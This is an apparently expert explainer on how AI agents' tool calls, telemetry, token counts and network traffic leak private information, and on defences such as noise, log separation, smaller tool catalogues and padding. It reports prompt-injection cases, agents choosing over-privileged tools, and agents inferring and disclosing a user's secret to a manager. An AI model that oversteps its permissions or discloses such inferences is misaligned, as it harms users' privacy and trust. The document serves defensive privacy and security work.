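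Many dashboards hide small totals to protect individuals. Hiding figures that cover fewer than five people doesn't protect Ben, because the two figures cover nine and eight people. Raising the minimum to eight doesn't help either, and for any minimum k, someone can compare a group of k + 1 people with a group of k. Requiring a minimum number of calls has the same weakness, because 47 and 31 both exceed any threshold that would leave the dashboard useful for this team.

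Hiding a figure inside a table can fail too. If the dashboard divides the team's 47 searches among three offices and shows 31, 14 and a blank, a reader can subtract to find that the blank is 2. The designer also has to hide either a second office's figure or the total.

When call counts are updated frequently, comparing successive totals can reveal when individual calls were made. If a team's running total rises from 412 to 413 at 9:02, someone on the team made a call at that moment, and a colleague who sees that only Ana is at her desk can guess that she made it. Reporting only monthly totals hides the time of each call.

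Publishing totals only for large, fixed groups that don't overlap prevents most of these subtractions, but not all. Eight people who know their own numbers can subtract them from a total for nine to find the ninth person's. A reader may also estimate a new member's number by comparing the months before and after they joined, although changes in everyone else's work make that estimate less certain.

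### Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published figure, regardless of what else they know. The publisher adds random noise, chosen so that the figure would have been almost as likely without that person's data. In the formal definition, D and D′ are two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, M is the noisy publishing method, and A is any set of possible outputs. The method has privacy parameter ε (epsilon) if

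Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A]

for every such D, D′ and A. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, no output can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with Ben's data as without it. If his manager thought there was a 10% chance that Ben had made his 16 searches, and a 90% chance that he had made none, the published figure could raise that estimate to 23% at most.

The amount of noise depends on how far one person can change the total. Suppose that the company counts at most 20 searches per person, so that someone who makes 50 contributes 20. A common method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides, with scale

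b = maximum contribution / ε = 20 / 1 = 20.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 20 ≈ 28. It changes the figure by more than 14 half the time, and by more than 60 one time in 20. The team's total of 47 might appear as 20, 80 or a negative number.

With independent noise in both totals, subtracting one from the other gives 16 plus noise with a standard deviation of 40, which hides the true difference. But the noise also makes the team's figure nearly useless. For a company whose employees made 15,000 searches, the same noise would be an error of about 0.2%, so differential privacy suits company-wide statistics much better than dashboards for small teams.

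Repeated publication weakens the protection, because the values of ε add. If the company publishes a figure every day for 30 days with ε = 1 each time, and Ben can contribute to all of them, the total is ε = 30. The corresponding ratio, e<sup>30</sup>, is about 10 trillion, a limit so loose that it guarantees almost no protection.

If the dashboard adds fresh noise to the same two March totals every day, a viewer can average the results. After 30 days, the average difference is still centered on 16, but its standard deviation has fallen from 40 to 40/√30 ≈ 7, so Ben's searches are visible again.

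The company could avoid this by drawing the noise once and showing the same noisy figure each time. If it needs 30 different daily totals with a combined ε of 1, each gets ε = 1/30. The noise in each total then has a scale of 600 and a standard deviation of about 850, so one monthly figure would usually be better. The ε values for separate tool totals also add up when one person can appear in all of them.

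Noise is also unsuitable for bills, which have to be exact. A company can instead give its finance team the exact cost for each department without breaking it down by tool or person. Adding noise to published totals does not hide anything from people who can read the underlying records.

### What telemetry records with content capture off

Agent software sends those underlying records, called telemetry, to a monitoring system. Many products use OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records each operation as a "span" with a name, start and end times, and further details.

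OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording an identifier for each tool call, along with the tool's name, description and type. If the call fails, the span must include the type of error. Arguments and results are optional, and the standard advises against recording a model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default. With content capture off, the log would omit the text of Ana's question but include a span named `execute_tool get_parental_leave_balance`.

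The tool's name appears in its own field and in the span's name. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.41 of the conventions made the tool's name a required part of the span's name. A company that wants to remove tool names from its logs has to change both, and probably the description too.

For records of the agent as a whole, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends including counts of input and output tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes and for which its provider usually charges. It also calls for a conversation identifier when one is available and, where relevant, a data source identifier, which might be `hr-leave` in Ana's case. The conventions exclude the full tool catalogue by default, but the stated reason is its size.

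These conventions are not final. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release there by 21 August. Products may therefore differ from the standard and from one another.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes the telemetry of Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop application. By default, it exports only metadata, but that metadata is more detailed than OpenTelemetry's tool span:

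| Information | OpenTelemetry's conventions | Cowork's default export |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Recommended | Included |
| Arguments | Only if enabled | Only if enabled |
| Size of the result | No field in the tool span | Included, in bytes |
| Failure | Type of error | Error message |
| Token counts | Recommended for the agent | Included for each model request, with estimated cost |
| Links between records | Conversation identifier, if available | Session, prompt and position in the sequence |
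| User | No field in the tool span | Email address in every event |

Every Cowork event also lists the folders the user has selected on the computer, so a folder called `Orion acquisition` would appear in the log even with content capture off. An error message could include part of an argument, such as a file name.

For tools connected through MCP, Cowork records the server and tool names in an additional field, `tool_parameters`. Elastic, which makes log-analysis software, lists a field of the same name among those that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, omits by default. An administrator should inspect a few exported events to see which names a product records, since the label "metadata only" doesn't make this clear.

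Tool calls can also carry telemetry outside the company. Anthropic says that when optional tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's service, requests to remote MCP servers include a `traceparent` header, which contains an identifier linking the operations in one trace. An outside provider could use this identifier to count the calls that one prompt produced, and two providers could use it to match their records. OpenObserve describes sending the identifier in the body of an MCP message instead, so a gateway that removes it from outgoing requests has to check both the header and the body.

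#### What token counts reveal

Token counts can reveal changes in the tool catalogue, because the catalogue is part of the prompt. If tool definitions average 250 tokens each, 40 tools add 10,000 tokens to each request to the model.

Someone who sees only a monthly bill can't separate the tool catalogue's tokens from those in the questions, instructions and results. Token counts for each request are more informative because the shortest requests consist mostly of the catalogue and the fixed instructions. If the size of these requests rises from 12,400 to 12,650 tokens overnight, the company may have added a tool or lengthened the instructions. Counts of tokens read from the provider's cache can help isolate the unchanging part of the prompt.

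Successive requests can also reveal the size of a tool's result, because the runtime normally sends the whole conversation again after each call. Suppose that the model receives 12,400 tokens and writes a 60-token tool call, and that the next request contains 12,760. The result was about

12,760 − 12,400 − 60 = 300 tokens.

These inferences are based on how agents build prompts, and the figures are invented. Measuring their accuracy would require testing a real agent with a known tool catalogue. An agent that loads tool definitions only when it needs them would produce a less regular pattern.

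### Keeping enough to investigate an incident

Security teams need detailed logs, which makes it hard to solve the problem by recording less. Suppose a malicious web page causes Ben's agent to email a confidential file to an outsider. Investigators have to establish whose agent sent it, which page came before it and who received it. They couldn't learn any of this from noisy monthly totals. Cowork's default events would show the order and times of the calls, but not the email's recipient. Niemi, writing for Elastic, notes that the events also distinguish calls a user approved from calls the software approved automatically, which helps to show whether Ben agreed to send the file.

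Ana has the opposite interests. Mohammadi and colleagues found that someone reading shortened log entries can infer topics almost as well as the tool provider can. Investigators can't know in advance which records they will need, so a company that deletes everything sensitive will sometimes delete evidence. But most people who look at agent statistics aren't investigating anything and don't need the same records.

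A company can therefore divide its records by purpose:

| Record | Who can read it | Starting point for retention |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals for large groups, with noise if needed | Managers | Two years |
| Exact costs by department, without tool names | Finance staff | As long as accounting rules require |
| Individual calls, with a code in place of the user's name | Security team | 90 days |
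| Table that matches codes to employees | Someone outside the employees' line of management, for a specific case | 90 days |
| Arguments and results | Investigators, with a second person's approval | 14–30 days |

The periods of 90 days, 14–30 days and two years are suggestions, not figures from a standard. A company should compare them with how long it took to discover past incidents. If it usually discovers intrusions after four months, 90 days is too short. When an investigation begins, the team can copy the relevant records to a case file, so that routine deletion continues for everyone else's records. A legal hold may require the company to keep more.

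Existing tools support some separation of this data. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store content separately and keep only a reference in the span, so that each can have its own access controls. Claude Code can send its totals and its event logs to different systems, so a manager's dashboard does not need access to individual calls.

Hiding users' identities takes more work. Cowork includes the user's email address in every event, so Anthropic advises companies concerned about this to filter or redact it in their own monitoring system. Replacing the email address alone isn't enough, because the events also contain account and device identifiers. Claude Code can add a team label to every total and event, which may make differencing easy if the team is small. Administrators can leave such labels out of the totals.

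Fixed employee codes, like fixed tool aliases, become easier to interpret over time, so the company should give each employee a new code every month. Whoever keeps the table matching codes to employees can still link a person's codes when an investigation covers more than a month.

In a small company, one person may administer the agent, read the logs and manage Ana. Separate permissions don't help if that person holds all of them. The company could ask an outside firm to keep the matching table, or it could shorten retention and accept that some investigations will fail. In a larger company, the security team can still see sensitive patterns, so someone outside the team should regularly check who has searched the logs. That reviewer should ask for an explanation if anyone has searched for one employee's records without an open case.

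## Giving the agent fewer tools

Restricting the logs hides calls from some readers, but the calls still take place. A company can prevent some of them by removing tools that an agent doesn't need. This limits what network operators and tool providers can learn, as well as log readers. It can also backfire, because if only three employees have a particular tool catalogue, anyone who sees that catalogue can narrow the user down to those three.

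### Omitting a tool and blocking its calls

Suppose Ana and Ben's company has 64 tools, and Ana's work never requires `legal_hold_search_berlin`. The company can omit this tool from her agent's catalogue, or list it and block any calls to it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that blocks calls by checking each one against a set of rules before it reaches the tool. If no rule permits the call, the agent receives an error explaining the denial and can change its plan.

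Such an error is useful to the agent, but blocking leaves more for an observer to record:

| What an observer could record | Tool omitted | Tool listed, calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Absent from this agent's catalogue | Visible to anyone who sees the catalogue |
| Refusals | None, unless someone guesses the name | One for each attempt |
| Timing | No calls to time | A quick error, often followed by a different call |
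| Number of calls | Always zero | The number of attempts |

If calls are blocked before they leave the company, the tool's provider sees none in either case, but the gateway's log still contains the attempts.

Where the company omits the tool also matters. If the server leaves it out of the list for Ana's credential, the tool's name never leaves the server. If the runtime removes it just before writing the model's prompt, every machine between the server and the runtime has already handled the full list.

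An omitted tool still needs a permission check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they control which tools the model can see but don't, by default, authorise each call. Some agents can also reach tools that aren't in the prompt. In OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the model normally finds outside tools by searching, but it can load one directly by calling its full name. The server should therefore refuse calls to omitted tools, with the same reply it gives for tool names that don't exist.

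An agent that loses a tool still has the task it needed the tool for. If Ana's agent loses `get_parental_leave_balance`, it may search the web for parental-leave rules instead. The personnel-software vendor then learns nothing, but a search company receives the topic in plain words. A company should check what its agent does without a tool before counting the removal as an improvement.

### A ceiling on the sequence of tools

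If an agent has n tools and makes k calls, it can use the tools in n<sup>k</sup> different orders. An observer who sees only the sequence of tool names can therefore learn, on average, at most

log<sub>2</sub>(n<sup>k</sup>) = k × log<sub>2</sub> n bits.

For six calls, the limit depends on the size of the catalogue as follows:

| Tools in the catalogue | Possible sequences | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
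| 64 | About 69 billion | 36 bits |
| 16 | About 17 million | 24 bits |
| 4 | 4,096 | 12 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

These figures are theoretical maximums, which an agent would reach only if it used every sequence equally often. If an agent with four tools uses one for 70% of its calls and each of the others for 10%, choosing independently each time, six calls carry about 8.1 bits instead of 12. Some of those bits reveal nothing about the user, because a model may handle the same question differently on different days.

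A lower ceiling doesn't guarantee privacy. Identifying one of 30 equally likely topics takes 4.9 bits, so a sequence with a ceiling of 12 bits can easily reveal the topic. Even with two tools, the ceiling over six calls is 6 bits. The choice of tools to remove therefore matters more than the number removed. Removing 20 tools with names like `search_docs` may help less than removing one whose name identifies a lawsuit.

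### Choosing a smaller catalogue

A company can reduce its catalogues in five steps:

1. List the tools, their providers and the destinations they contact, and count how many runs used each tool over the past few months.
2. Group tasks that need similar tools, such as contract review or questions about leave.
3. Find the smallest set of tools that completes each group's tasks.
4. Omit the other tools from the listing and refuse calls to them.
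5. Review the sets when tools, jobs or tasks change.

Descriptions alone aren't enough for the first step. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described only as writing a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the text to a metrics service, so one call creates two records. Adam and colleagues propose analysing the tool's code automatically to find such behaviour, and they tried this on one real server. The method needs access to the code, which a company may not have if an outside provider runs the tool.

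Past use is a helpful guide, but it overstates what tasks require. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after the weaker tool had failed temporarily. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. A company that keeps every tool that appears in its logs will therefore keep some that no task needed. It can find these by rerunning sample tasks with a smaller set of tools.

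Instructing an agent is less effective than removing tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, prompt instructions gave only limited protection after temporary failures. Labels did better in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), where telling agents how much power each tool had reduced over-privileged choices on every model that made them at a measurable rate. The paper still presents labels as an addition to outside enforcement rather than a replacement for it. An agent can ignore a label, and the label gives anyone else who sees the catalogue another clue about the tool.

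For the third step, software can compute a minimal set of permissions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) groups tools by the permission that unlocks them and treats a permission that unlocks more tools as more sensitive. A solver then finds the least sensitive permissions that cover every call in the agent's plan. Language models did worse on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, with commercial models reaching 70–83% optimality and open models 20–34%. The solver also found that six real connectors, which link assistants to such applications, had more permissions than they needed.

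There may be more than one smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where two sets are both minimal but neither contains the other, and points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique. When two sets work equally well, a company concerned about leakage should prefer the one that more of its employees already have, as the calculation below shows.

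The review in the fifth step can also reveal information, because a new tool that appears on a Tuesday afternoon shows when the event that prompted it happened. A company can avoid this by making ordinary changes on a fixed day each month, but it shouldn't delay removing a dangerous tool.

These steps remove calls the agent doesn't need to make, but they don't disguise the others. In experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues, an allow-list left the adversary's success unchanged because the approved calls carried the same information as before.

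### Fixed sets, task-by-task selection and loading on demand

A company can fix each catalogue before a session, choose one for each task, or let the agent load tools as it works:

| Approach | When the choice is made | What an observer may record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set for each role | Before the session | One list, which points to the role | Unusual tasks need a person or another route |
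| Selection for each task | After the user's request | A different list for each kind of task | The selector may leave out a tool that the task needs |
| Loading on demand | While the agent works | Each search and the tools it loads | Extra steps, and searches that miss the right tool |

Fixed tool sets disclose the least during a session because they don't change, but they handle unusual requests poorly. If Ben needs a tool outside the legal set once a year, he may have to ask a colleague to run the search.

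Choosing tools for each task often involves guessing which ones the agent will need, though it seems more precise. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email. The agent learns only after reading the email that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. A selector that chose the tools in advance would have omitted the Slack tool.

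Progent lets a language model revise the rules on the agent's tool use during the task. A separate solver checks each revision. Revisions that only narrow what the agent may do are applied automatically, and the rest need approval. In AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed approval. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A simpler defence in the same test used a language model to choose the tools the task needed and removed the rest before the agent started. With this defence, the agent completed fewer tasks than with Progent, and more attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each tool was either fully available or removed, so any tool kept for the task was also available to the attacker.

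These results concern attacks in which a malicious email or web page tries to misuse the agent. They don't show how much an observer could infer from the agent's normal calls. Progent may give an observer more information. If its rules expand after the agent reads an email, the expansion reveals something about the email, and a request for human approval creates a pause. MiniScope also asks users for permission as new needs arise. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation in 18–60% of cases, depending on the type of user. Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, cost and delay (at most 7% more running time), but not how much these requests reveal.

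#### What a search for tools reveals

Companies mostly adopt loading on demand to save money. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) estimates that including the definitions of 120 tools in each of 30 turns would use about 1.42 million tokens. A large catalogue can also make a model less accurate at choosing tools. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, this happens to Claude models once they have more than 30–50 tools.

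With tool search, the model starts with a search function and perhaps a few common tools. It searches for others when it needs them, and the service adds their full definitions to the conversation. Tests by the companies that sell these models found clear savings, and Anthropic also reported better accuracy:

| Test | Tokens used | Task results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | About 85% fewer for tool definitions | Accuracy rose from 49% to 74% |
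| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 85% fewer for tool definitions | Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 88.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4, 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers, as reported by VentureBeat | 47% fewer in total | Same accuracy |

The loading method can matter. *Skill Blocks* (2026) tests on-demand loading of skills, which are written instructions rather than tools. On 84 simulated science tasks, an agent that received all its instructions at the start completed 57. With one method of loading them on demand, the agent completed 62, and with another it completed 50. With so few tasks, the gap between 57 and 62 could easily be chance, but the result of 50 is a reason to test a method before relying on it.

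None of these tests measured what an observer could learn, and shrinking the prompt doesn't necessarily reduce what is disclosed. With Anthropic's built-in search, each request to Anthropic still includes every tool's full definition, so anyone who can read the requests sees all the tools, even though the model sees fewer. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model still sees the name and description of each deferred function unless the developer has put the functions in a group. It then first sees only the group's name and description.

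Observers may also be able to tell when an agent loads tools. Suppose Ana's agent searches for "parental leave" tools. Anthropic's search returns up to five matches by default, so the response might name `get_parental_leave_balance` and `absence_risk_score` even if the agent calls only the first. Someone with a log of the model's responses would see both names. When the service streams its response, the search also creates a pause that a network observer might detect. The next request is longer because it contains the loaded definitions, so someone who can see token counts may notice the load as well.

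A company can reduce this leak by running the search itself. OpenAI lets an application do the search and return whichever tools it chooses, including ones that weren't in the original request. The company could divide its 64 tools into eight fixed groups of eight and always return a whole group. A load would then disclose at most log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits, compared with 6 bits for a single tool. A group name such as `personnel` would reveal less than `get_parental_leave_balance`, but the prompt would contain seven extra definitions. Anyone who sees the tool name in the call that follows can still identify the specific tool.

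### When a catalogue identifies its user

Suppose that the company gives the lawyers on the Berlin case a catalogue with exactly the tools that the case requires. It also replaces every revealing name with a neutral alias. Of 1,000 agent sessions that week, three use this catalogue. An observer who sees that a session has it learns

log<sub>2</sub>(1,000 / 3) ≈ 8.4 bits,

because 1,000 possible sessions have shrunk to three. If all 1,000 sessions had the same catalogue, seeing it would give log<sub>2</sub>(1,000 / 1,000) = 0 bits.

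The aliases don't prevent this, because an observer only has to tell one catalogue from another, and the number of tools or the size of the list may be enough. Once another clue connects the catalogue with the Berlin case, the observer can link every later session that uses it to the case.

The average over all sessions can hide the problem:

| Catalogues for 1,000 sessions | Most revealing catalogue | Average |
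|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four, used by 400, 300, 200 and 100 sessions | 3.3 bits | 1.85 bits |
| The same four, but three sessions from the smallest group get their own | 8.4 bits | 1.87 bits |
| A different one for every session | 10 bits | 10 bits |

Giving the three Berlin sessions their own catalogue raises the average by only 0.02 bits, because it affects so few sessions. These are the sessions the company wants to protect, so it should check its rarest catalogue rather than the average.

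The ceiling on sequences can also make a tailored catalogue look safer than it is. If the Berlin catalogue has four tools, the catalogue and six calls together have a ceiling of about 8.4 + 12 = 20.4 bits, while six calls from a shared catalogue of 64 tools have a ceiling of 36 bits. But anyone who sees the tailored catalogue gains its 8.4 bits before the agent makes a call, and real agents using the shared catalogue may reveal far less than 36 bits.

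Catalogues should therefore be small, to limit what calls can reveal, and widely shared, to limit what the catalogue itself can reveal. The company should also choose them before any software reads private data. If it chooses Ben's catalogue from his job title alone, an observer who already knows the title learns nothing more from the catalogue. But anyone who sees a catalogue that a program chose after reading Ben's files can infer something about what they contain.

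The user's request is private data too. If a program reads Ana's question and then gives her agent a set of leave tools, anyone who can see the set can tell what topic she asked about, even if she closes the window before the agent calls anything.

Choosing tools early can leave the agent unable to finish some tasks. Shi and colleagues compared rules that stayed fixed after the user's request with rules that could expand during the task. The fixed rules stopped many attacks, since the goal was often clear from the request, but the agent completed more tasks when the rules could expand. The fixed rules were still based on the request, so an agent whose tools were chosen from its job title alone would probably need a broader set to complete as many tasks.

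#### Keeping shared catalogues safe

A company can set a minimum for how many people share a catalogue. If at least 50 of every 1,000 employees share each catalogue, a catalogue reveals at most log<sub>2</sub>(1,000 / 50) ≈ 4.3 bits about which employee is using it. The company should count people rather than sessions, because Ben could account for 50 sessions himself. The people who share a catalogue should also work on different things, because if all 50 work on the Berlin case, the catalogue still reveals the case.

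This rule conflicts with ordinary security practice. A security engineer would rather give Ben's agent only the tools his case requires, because an attacker who takes over the agent can misuse every tool it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests a way to satisfy both aims. It describes several kinds of limits, including which tools an agent can see, which arguments it can use and how much data it receives. The company can let agents see a broad set of tools while tightly restricting the arguments and data. All its lawyers could have the same `matter_search` tool, while the server checks whether Ben may search for `matter="berlin"`. The catalogue then reveals only that its user is probably a lawyer.

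A rare tool that can't be generalised in this way should be either in a widely shared catalogue or in none. The company could leave `falcon2_trial_results` out of every agent's catalogue and let the few people who need the results open them directly. Some tools, such as one that can send large payments, are too dangerous to share widely, and limiting them to a few agents is worth the extra disclosure.

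### Replacing many tools with one

The smallest possible catalogue contains one general tool that can do almost anything, such as a tool that runs code. Every call then has the same name, so the names can carry no information about the request. Ana's log would show `run_code` three times instead of a search for leave policy, a leave balance and a calendar lookup.

Giving an agent fewer tools moves information from the tool names to other parts of the trace. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) examined the commands that agents sent through Bash, a tool that runs text commands. Agents working on databases relied heavily on dbt, a program for transforming data, while those working on the web used curl, which fetches web addresses. A log that omits tool arguments would hide these commands, but the computer's own record of running programs might still show them.

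Destinations are harder to hide than tool names. If Ana's code contacts the personnel-software vendor, the network operator can see the connection, whatever the tool is called. The code may also repeat a request for every item in a file, as Ben's currency program did. The company could limit which domains the code can reach (see "Padding, batching and decoy traffic").

Which tool names disappear depends on where the code runs. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experimental mode in OpenCode, one of the 11 coding agents it studies. The mode replaces the list of MCP tools with a single `execute` tool, and the model writes scripts that call the original tools. The model's tool calls then all have the same name, but the original tools' providers, and any gateway between them and the script, still receive the script's calls as before.

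A general tool also removes much of the security that a small catalogue was supposed to provide. An attacker who controls an agent with code execution can do whatever the code's permissions allow, whereas a calendar lookup would only let them read a calendar. For Ana's three simple lookups, a shared catalogue of ordinary tools would be better.

### Harmless results that combine into a secret

An agent can disclose something sensitive by combining the results of tools that are harmless on their own. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that prepares an expense report. A bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, the contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes "non-compete validity". The agent combines these and tells the user's manager that the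 user may be looking for another job.

To measure this, the researchers created 1,000 tasks with six tools each. Each task required two to five of those tools, and each required tool returned information needed for the task and one fragment of a secret that no single result revealed. The model chose tools based on their descriptions, received stored results and wrote an answer. On average, the six models tested completed 98.0% of the tasks but stated or clearly implied the secret in 88.6%.

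Qiao and colleagues measured leakage through the text of the answer, not through a side channel, and they excluded tool-call logs. But they did test whether giving the agent fewer tools reduces leakage. When they removed the unnecessary tools for two of the models, leakage went from 85.9% to 85.5%, a difference well within chance.

The benchmark's design explains much of this. The task required every tool that held a fragment needed to infer the secret, so removing unnecessary tools couldn't remove any fragments. The models had also already chosen exactly the right tools for about nine tasks in ten. The result shows that an agent with a minimal catalogue can still combine the information it legitimately needs, but the benchmark didn't test cases where a fragment comes from an unnecessary tool. An expense report hardly requires a search history, for example, and without that tool the agent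 would have lost its clue about the non-compete clause.

Leakage was higher for tasks that combined more tools:

| Necessary tools | Secrets disclosed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78.7% |
| 3 | 90.9% |
| 4 | 91.4% |
| 5 | 93.4% |

Most of the increase in leakage comes between two tools and three. The tasks also differed, so the figures don't prove that removing one tool from a five-tool task would reduce leakage. Without that tool, the agent could no longer complete the task properly. Splitting the work between agents that each see only some of the results might help, but only if no agent or person combines those results.

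Changing the model's behaviour had more effect than removing tools. Qiao and colleagues used examples from the 1,000 tasks to train one model to complete its work without stating unnecessary conclusions. On 500 new tasks, the training reduced leakage from 78.4% to 64.8%, while task completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%. Such training improves the answer but doesn't change the tool calls. Even if Ana's agent learned never to mention a pregnancy, the log would still list the leave policy, the leave balance and the September calendar in that order.

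## Padding, batching and decoy traffic

A company that has reduced its agents' tool catalogues still has to send the remaining calls. It can change how they look from outside by altering their size, timing, number or visible destination. Each method hides a particular signal from particular observers:

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Exact sizes | Network operator | Extra traffic |
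| Batching | Sizes and times of individual pieces | Network operator | Text arrives in bursts |
| Release at fixed times | How long a tool took | Network operator, and providers of later calls | Waiting |
| Random delay | Small differences in time, until the observer has enough samples | The same observers | Some waiting |
| Dummy calls | Which calls are real | Network operator; the tool provider only if the dummies are convincing | Fees, rate limits, false records |
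| Relay | The destination | Network operator near the agent | Delay, and trust in the relay |
| Fewer or more general websites | Destinations that reveal the topic | Network operator | Missing sources |

None of these methods does much against someone who reads the agent's own log, because the log contains the tool names.

### Padding sizes

Padding adds meaningless bytes to a message so that its length reveals less. Zhang and colleagues describe a common scheme in which a chat service combines the words produced within a short time into one packet and pads it to a multiple of, for example, 32 bytes. A 4-letter word and an 11-letter word then look the same. But a 300-byte leave balance grows only to 320 bytes, and a one-megabyte image stays about the same size, so an observer can still easily tell them apart.

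Hiding larger differences requires coarser steps. Suppose results range from 300 bytes to one megabyte, and the service rounds each up to a power of two, from 512 to 1,048,576 bytes. An observer can distinguish only 12 sizes, so a result's size reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> 12 ≈ 3.6 bits, and no result more than doubles in size. Padding every result to 1,048,576 bytes would reduce the information revealed by size to zero, but the 300-byte leave balance would grow about 3,500-fold.

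The sender has to add the padding, so Ana's company can pad its requests to the personnel-software vendor, but only the vendor can pad the replies.

### Releasing results at fixed times

Padding doesn't change the pause while a tool runs. To hide its length, the runtime can hold each result until the next tick of a timer. Suppose that three tools return results after 0.3, 1.1 and 4.6 seconds:

| Result ready after | Release with 2-second ticks | With 4-second ticks | With 5-second ticks |
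|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.1 seconds | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4.6 seconds | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Average delay | 1.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

With two-second ticks, an observer can no longer tell the 0.3-second tool from the 1.1-second tool. The average delay is (1.7 + 0.9 + 1.4) / 3 ≈ 1.3 seconds. If the three tools are equally likely, the observer learns an average of 0.9 bits about which tool ran from the time, instead of 1.6.

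A longer tick isn't always better. Four-second ticks add two seconds to the average delay without hiding anything more, while five-second ticks hide all three tools and add less delay. A company should therefore measure how long its tools take before choosing an interval.

The timer should start with each call. If the ticks instead follow a clock that runs independently of the calls, a call may begin before a tick and finish after it. With two-second ticks, this happens to 15% of the 0.3-second calls and 55% of the 1.1-second calls. An observer who sees many calls could use these percentages to tell the tools apart.

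Delays also add up. An average delay of 1.3 seconds per call would make a task with six calls in a row take about eight seconds longer. Holding results hides nothing from the provider that ran the tool, because the provider already knows how long the tool took.

### Why random delay is weaker

A random delay can cost less time, but an observer can average it out. Suppose that one tool takes 50 milliseconds longer than another, and the runtime adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. The average of 64 observations has a standard error of

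200 / √64 = 25 milliseconds,

so the 50-millisecond difference is two standard errors wide. This assumes that the observer already knows one tool's average. An observer who has to measure both needs 128 observations of each for the same precision. Doubling the standard deviation of the delay would quadruple these numbers.

The observer may do even better by looking at the fastest replies. The added delay can't be negative, and some replies will have almost none. If the runtime draws delays evenly from 0 to 693 milliseconds (a standard deviation of 200), the shortest of 64 delays will average only 11 milliseconds. Network variation makes this method less exact.

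Fixed release times don't have this weakness as long as both tools always finish before the same tick. But a tool that usually takes 1.9 seconds will sometimes miss a two-second tick, and over time those misses can identify it.

### Defences tested on chatbots

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested three defences against their attack, which detects questions about money laundering in encrypted chatbot traffic. They measured the effect of padding by comparing live traffic with and without it, and simulated batching and packet injection by altering recorded traffic.

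| Defence | Model | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, not accuracy. According to McDonald and Bar Or, random guessing would score 50%. They chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect. In the simulations, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models.

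Results from services that already batch their output are less encouraging. Qwen2.5-Plus sent an estimated 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99.1%. It scored 91.2% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent 6 tokens at a time, and 83.5% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent 55. Factors other than batch size also affect the score, since it was just 77.5% for Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent one token at a time.

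Packet injection mixes fake packets with the real ones. It doesn't delay the text, but it typically doubles or triples the traffic. Its effect on the attack varied widely. When the attack used only packet sizes, its score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1 on Azure, but rose slightly for Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 81.0% to 81.7%.

A fall of four or five points can matter more than it appears to. In the main test, without padding, the attack scored 98.6% against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 93.4% against the Azure version. In McDonald and Bar Or's projection to a network where conversations about money laundering are rare, the attack could catch half of them on OpenAI's version without a false alarm. On Azure's version, when it caught 10% of them, only 2.3% of its alarms were correct. These projected figures are as uncertain as the rest of that projection.

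Scores from separate tests aren't directly comparable. In the main test, the type of classifier later used to evaluate padding scored 91.3% against Azure's GPT-4o mini without padding, lower than the 92.9% it later scored with padding. The later test's drop from 97.5% without padding to 92.9% with it is informative because the researchers collected both sets of traffic in parallel.

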